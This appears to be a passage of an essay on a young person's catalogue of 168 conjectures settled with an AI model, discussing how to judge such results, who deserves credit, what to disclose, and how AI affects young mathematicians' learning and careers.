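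Even OpenAI's release was mixed. Leech and colleagues report that 90 of its 372 problems are among the 500 that an AI-made ranking places highest, so about three-quarters are not. OpenAI presents 63% of the 372 as full solutions and 27% as solutions of special cases.

Mention counts can mislead, though, because they favour old problems with simple statements, and a conjecture from last month's paper has had no time to collect mentions. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* explains that the organisation used mathematicians' opinions to sort its own collection of open problems into tiers of significance. Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind use a scale that runs from negligible novelty, through publishable research, to a landmark breakthrough. Such ratings depend on who gives them. For an obscure conjecture, the person who proposed it can explain what the answer was meant to be useful for.

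Removing easy problems can be useful in itself. Quanta Magazine (2026) quotes Thomas Bloom's hope that modern techniques would clear away the more obscure Erdős problems and leave "a core of interesting, difficult problems". Davis's catalogue could do the same for the lists it draws on, but only if it also recorded the conjectures that the model failed to settle, since those would be the start of such a core.

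### Consequences

Proving a conjecture can also establish results that depend on it. Mathematicians had already proved many theorems that assume the Riemann hypothesis, and the November proof made them unconditional before anyone had understood the proof. One of these theorems, from 1976, limits the error in the standard estimate for the number of primes below x. It shows that the error is less than √x ln(x)/(8π) whenever x is at least 2,657. For the roughly 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, the error is under 1.1 million.

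Little else depends on most conjectures. The conjecture that n² + n + 41 is prime for every natural number n fails at n = 40, and refuting it changes nothing else. A catalogue entry could show that its result matters more by listing published theorems that assume the conjecture, or other open problems that the result settles. OpenAI's August paper on extremal numbers, for example, settled two Erdős problems.

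Disproving a conjecture removes the support for every theorem that assumed it. How badly the conjecture fails also matters. The excess of false alarms in Dobriban's counterexample was so small that scientists who use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure have little reason to stop.

### Methods that work elsewhere

A proof of a minor conjecture can still be valuable if it contains a new idea. The clearest example from an amateur is the proof of Erdős problem 1196, which Liam Price obtained with a single prompt. The write-up was poor, but Jared Lichtman, who had spent four years proving a related conjecture about primitive sets, said the proof was from "The Book". This was Erdős's name for an imaginary volume that holds the most elegant proof of every theorem.

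Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, was less enthusiastic. He told Nature that the result was "reasonably interesting", but he would not say even that about the earlier AI solutions to Erdős problems. Terence Tao pointed out that the solution implicitly linked whole numbers with probability.

In a small example of such a link, a random process starts at 12 and moves to a smaller number by dividing by 2, 3 or 4, the prime powers that divide 12. It divides by 2 or 4 with probability ln 2 ÷ ln 12 each, about 0.28, and by 3 with probability ln 3 ÷ ln 12, about 0.44. The probabilities add up to 1 because ln 2 + ln 2 + ln 3 = ln 12, and a similar rule works from any starting number above 1.

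Repeating the step gives a random chain such as 12, 6, 2, 1, in which every number divides the ones before it. No member of a primitive set divides another, so a chain can contain at most one member. The chances of it containing each member therefore add up to at most 1, which is also the limit in Erdős's conjecture.

Reuse is the best evidence that a method is valuable. After an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture in May, human researchers needed only a week to adapt the technique and disprove another major conjecture, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*.

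Models also use methods that people developed. Roman Sauer, a mathematician who contributed to Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), had a favourite trick of replacing a smooth shape with an object from a different branch of mathematics. OpenAI's October solutions used this trick, and two papers based on it, for two problems that Sauer thought "could not be farther apart".

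If the same argument settles twenty of Davis's conjectures, a general theorem that covers all twenty would be more useful than twenty separate catalogue entries. Such a theorem may be hard to notice in a long list, but sorting the entries by method as well as by subject would make it easier to spot.

### Proof indigestion

People can reuse a method only after they have understood it, and Tao has warned that they are falling behind. He gave the warning in a July lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia, which the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026) covers. Tao divided mathematical work into six stages: solving a problem, verifying the solution, communicating it, digesting it, accepting it and canonicalizing it. A result is canonical when it has a settled form and place in its field, as a theorem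 in a standard textbook does.

According to Duke Kunshan University's *AI × LEARNING* (2026), AI is speeding up the first stages, but Tao considers canonicalization the slowest and most valuable stage. As a result, proofs accumulate faster than mathematicians can absorb them, which Tao calls "proof indigestion". By July, the Erdős problems site had dozens of AI proofs that nobody had vouched for.

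A complete Lean proof takes an entry in Davis's catalogue through the first two stages. If a specialist needed two days to read and explain each entry, the whole catalogue would take 336 working days, well over a year. Some entries would take much less time, because a numerical counterexample like Lander and Parkin's can be a single line with hardly anything to digest.

Levent Alpöge tried to produce a readable version of the Riemann hypothesis proof but gave up on the result, which ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University objected that mathematics is about the question "why?" and that the proof does not answer it. Twenty-five leading mathematicians had made a similar complaint about AI companies in an open letter quoted in Mint's *OpenAI vs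 Mathematicians*. They argued that solving problems is only a proxy for understanding, and that mass-producing true-or-false answers could "destroy fertile ground".

Undigested results can also delay other people's research. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs for *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (2026). One respondent's project stalled for several weeks because of an AI-generated paper on a closely related question. The respondent could not work out what the paper's main theorem meant, and none of the paper's human authors could clarify it much. Anyone who publishes 168 results should expect other researchers to ask what some of them mean.

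### Who should get the credit

The November essay describes Davis as working "with" GPT-6.2 Astra but does not report who contributes what. Mathematicians have not agreed on how to credit such work.

Many would say that the author is the person who chose the conjecture, directed the model and checked the result. The Decoder reports that Abhishek Saha, a mathematics professor at Queen Mary University of London, used GPT-5.5 Pro to do in a day what would once have taken weeks, and compared this role to a conductor's. Choosing a good question also takes judgment. One respondent to the survey by Brandenberger and colleagues described a visitor who heard about a research group's unfinished project, then sent the group's leader an AI-generated proof for one of its problems. The group had agreed to use little AI on the project, and none to generate ideas. If only directing the model counted, the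 visitor would deserve full credit for work on a question that other people had found.

The human contribution can be very small, which is a problem for this view. Another respondent had a couple of papers that were essentially write-ups of proofs an AI had discovered. The papers helped the respondent's career, but the respondent was "not proud of them".

OpenAI says of its own papers that the model is the source of a result and people are responsible for its correctness. This describes a proof from a single prompt more accurately than an ordinary author line does. But outsiders often can't test a company's account of what its model did without help. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland said that people should treat claims about one-prompt solutions as unverified until they can use the model and reproduce the results, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major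 math problems*. Davis has an advantage here because GPT-6.2 Astra is on sale to the public. Anyone with the prompts could repeat an attempt, though the model might not succeed every time.

Naming the model as the source can also hide the people whose ideas it used. Sauer recognised the trick in the October papers, but few readers could have. In June, a working group of mathematicians and other scholars wrote in the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues, 2026) that models frequently fail to cite the human work they draw on. The group wants credit and responsibility to stay with people. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed the declaration.

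A third group thinks credit should depend on understanding. The Algorithmic Bridge reports that Brian Conrad of Stanford University called it "frankly completely outrageous" for Alpöge to release the Riemann hypothesis proof without fully understanding it. Tao was milder and noted that there was at least a human author to consult.

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has made this idea a rule for 2027. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, its organisers worry that people can now solve important problems without understanding them and would be unable to answer basic questions at the conference. Each submission therefore needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which a visible human author explains the problem, the main ideas and the difficulties. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow authors to use AI to prepare the slides but not to give the talk, and allow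 reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

STOC also limits each author to five submissions. Even with the limit, it lists 1,665 submissions for 2027, compared with about 800 for each of the two previous editions. Someone with 168 results in the right field could submit only five of them. Explaining all 168 on video, at 20 minutes each, would take 56 hours.

A video test can misjudge how well an author understands the work. Good speakers can rehearse an explanation without being able to go beyond it, and someone who is nervous may understand more than the recording shows. The test also measures what an author knows by the deadline, which may be quite different from what the author contributed to the discovery. It is still a sensible test for a conference, where people come to learn from one another.

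None of these views alone gives a satisfactory credit line, but a catalogue can combine them by listing who chose the conjecture, where the argument came from, who answers for errors and who can explain the proof. If the model supplied the whole argument, "Davis proved this conjecture" would be misleading. "GPT-6.2 Astra found this proof; Davis chose the conjecture and checked the Lean statement" would be fair if that is what happened. Davis could still claim authorship of the catalogue itself for selecting, checking and organising its 168 results.

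### What to disclose

The rules mathematicians have proposed overlap a good deal. Alper and colleagues ask that every paper include a section on the software and computing resources used. Authors should cite earlier results precisely and provide formal proofs where feasible. They should actively look for the sources of a model's ideas and say so if they can't trace them. The human authors alone are responsible for errors and missing citations.

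STOC requires authors to disclose any substantive use of AI, but not minor help with grammar or clarity. Its organisers also suggest that every paper include a paragraph on AI methods, even if it was written without AI. An advisory group on AI and mathematics recommended that OpenAI publish the model's name, the prompts and the computing costs. OpenAI only partly followed this advice in October. Engadget reports that it gave an average computing time but no times for individual problems, and Leech and colleagues found prompts for only ten of the results.

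Feng and colleagues propose a "human-AI interaction card" to accompany each result. The card shows the main exchanges between the person and the model, including the prompts and the outputs that mattered, so readers can see where each idea came from. Here is what one might contain for the conjecture that n² + n + 41 is always prime, with invented details:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Choice of conjecture | The user found it on a public list |
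| Model and date | GPT-6.2 Astra, November 20, 2026 |
| Attempts | Three, of which two failed; total cost $4 |
| First prompt | "Prove or disprove that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n from 0 upward" |
| User's later contribution | Told the model to test values of n above 39 |
| Model's contribution | Found n = 40 and the factors 41 × 41 |
| Earlier work used | None found |
| Who can explain the result | The user |

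The fifth row matters most for assigning credit. If the model had stopped at 39 each time, the user's suggestion would have been the decisive step, and an entry that recorded only the final answer would have left out the suggestion.

Writing 168 such cards by hand would be tedious, but most of the information could come straight from the saved chats. If Davis uses a standard prompt, it could appear once in the catalogue, with only the changes listed for each entry. Full chat logs may contain personal details, so a young person should publish only the mathematical parts.

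Alper and colleagues welcome newcomers and ask established mathematicians to make their standards clear to them. In return, they ask newcomers to respect the field's values. The rules make no exception for age, so a sixteen-year-old who publishes a result would have the same duty to cite earlier work as a professor.

### Hannah Cairo's counterexample

Hannah Cairo, by contrast, was 17 when she published a counterexample to the Mizohata–Takeuchi conjecture in February 2025. The conjecture dated from the 1980s and was well known to specialists in harmonic analysis, the study of how complicated functions break down into waves.

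The conjecture concerns waves whose frequencies all lie on a curved surface, such as a sphere. It is, roughly, that these waves cannot put much energy into a region if no straight line passes through much of it. Cairo constructed regions where the energy exceeds the predicted limit by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the region's size. This factor eventually passes any fixed number, so the conjecture is false. But it grows slowly, so a weaker version that allowed a little more energy could still have been true.

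Cairo first met a simpler case as a homework problem in a university course and spent months trying to prove the full conjecture. The attempts failed, but working out why suggested how to build a counterexample. The counterexample counts as one entry against 168, but by the measures mathematicians use it probably outweighs many obscure conjectures, because researchers cared about the question and had hoped to use the conjecture to sharpen related estimates.

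The credit is also simple, since Cairo found the argument and can explain every step. No interaction card is necessary.

### What each route teaches

A person who works as Cairo did learns why the obvious approaches fail, which often leads to the next idea. Several respondents to the survey by Brandenberger and colleagues feared losing this understanding. One had begun asking AI to explain difficult arguments and found that each explanation made the next argument harder to work through unaided. Another compared an AI proof to a bridge between two mountain peaks that people can cross safely without learning about the valley or why the bridge was needed.

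Others could understand papers faster with AI, because they no longer had to wait for an expert to answer each question, and they got stuck less often. But one of them had missed obvious ideas that the model didn't suggest, because it is hard to keep looking for ideas when a model has just offered several. These are personal accounts, and nobody has compared two groups of students who learned in different ways.

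Working through a catalogue of conjectures with a model can teach useful things that months on one problem may not. The user has to read many exact statements, test extreme cases, search the literature and learn some Lean, and encounters a wide range of mathematics. But the user can also skip the hardest part of each problem, and someone who handles nineteen conjectures a day has no time to work through it.

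Cairo's route has become riskier, however. According to The Decoder, Timothy Gowers, who won the Fields Medal in 1998, described two problems that a GPT model solved on its first attempt after he had spent considerable time on them. One survey respondent had already dropped at least two projects for fear that AI would solve them first. But a student who wants to learn doesn't need to be first. Davis could work on a conjecture by hand for a week before giving it to the model, or try to reprove an entry without looking at the model's argument. Either approach would produce fewer entries but teach Davis much more per conjecture.

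### How young mathematicians see their prospects

Someone Davis's age might wonder whether mathematics will still be a profession they can join. In the survey by Brandenberger and colleagues, 69.9% of respondents thought they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months. The Algorithmic Bridge's *New Survey* reports that only 9% thought they had become more likely to stay.

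The Indian news outlet Aaj Tak also reports, in *क्या भविष्य में खत्म हो जाएगी गणितज्ञों की नौकरी?*, that 76.3% of respondents expected AI to make it harder to get a tenure-track job, the usual path to a permanent university post. About the same share felt less motivated to do research, and 59% worried about whether mathematics would still be a rewarding career in ten years.

These figures show a loss of confidence, but they don't show whether people are leaving. The survey spread through university email lists and word of mouth, so people with strong feelings may have been more likely to answer. Its organisers call it an informal temperature check. Almost all the replies came before OpenAI's October release, and all came before the Riemann hypothesis proof, so the mood may well be worse now.

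Mathematicians were more hopeful in earlier interviews. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* drew on interviews with more than 20 mathematicians at the July congress, many of whom were optimistic about their own work in the near future. They included prominent professors, who have less to lose than a graduate student. Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal and was about to join OpenAI's safety team, expected AI to surpass professional mathematicians very soon. He still advised young people to keep learning and to engage with AI, because nobody knows how the world will turn out.

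Some respondents expected explanation to become the main human job, and one thought that specialising in teaching might offer better job security. If so, a young person who can explain ten results well may have better prospects than one who can only list 168. Another respondent wanted senior mathematicians to keep giving small projects to students even when ChatGPT could do them. Their own first paper began as a simple but tedious calculation that an older student needed. A model could do it now, but the respondent learned a lot from it, and the older student became a mentor for the rest of the doctorate.
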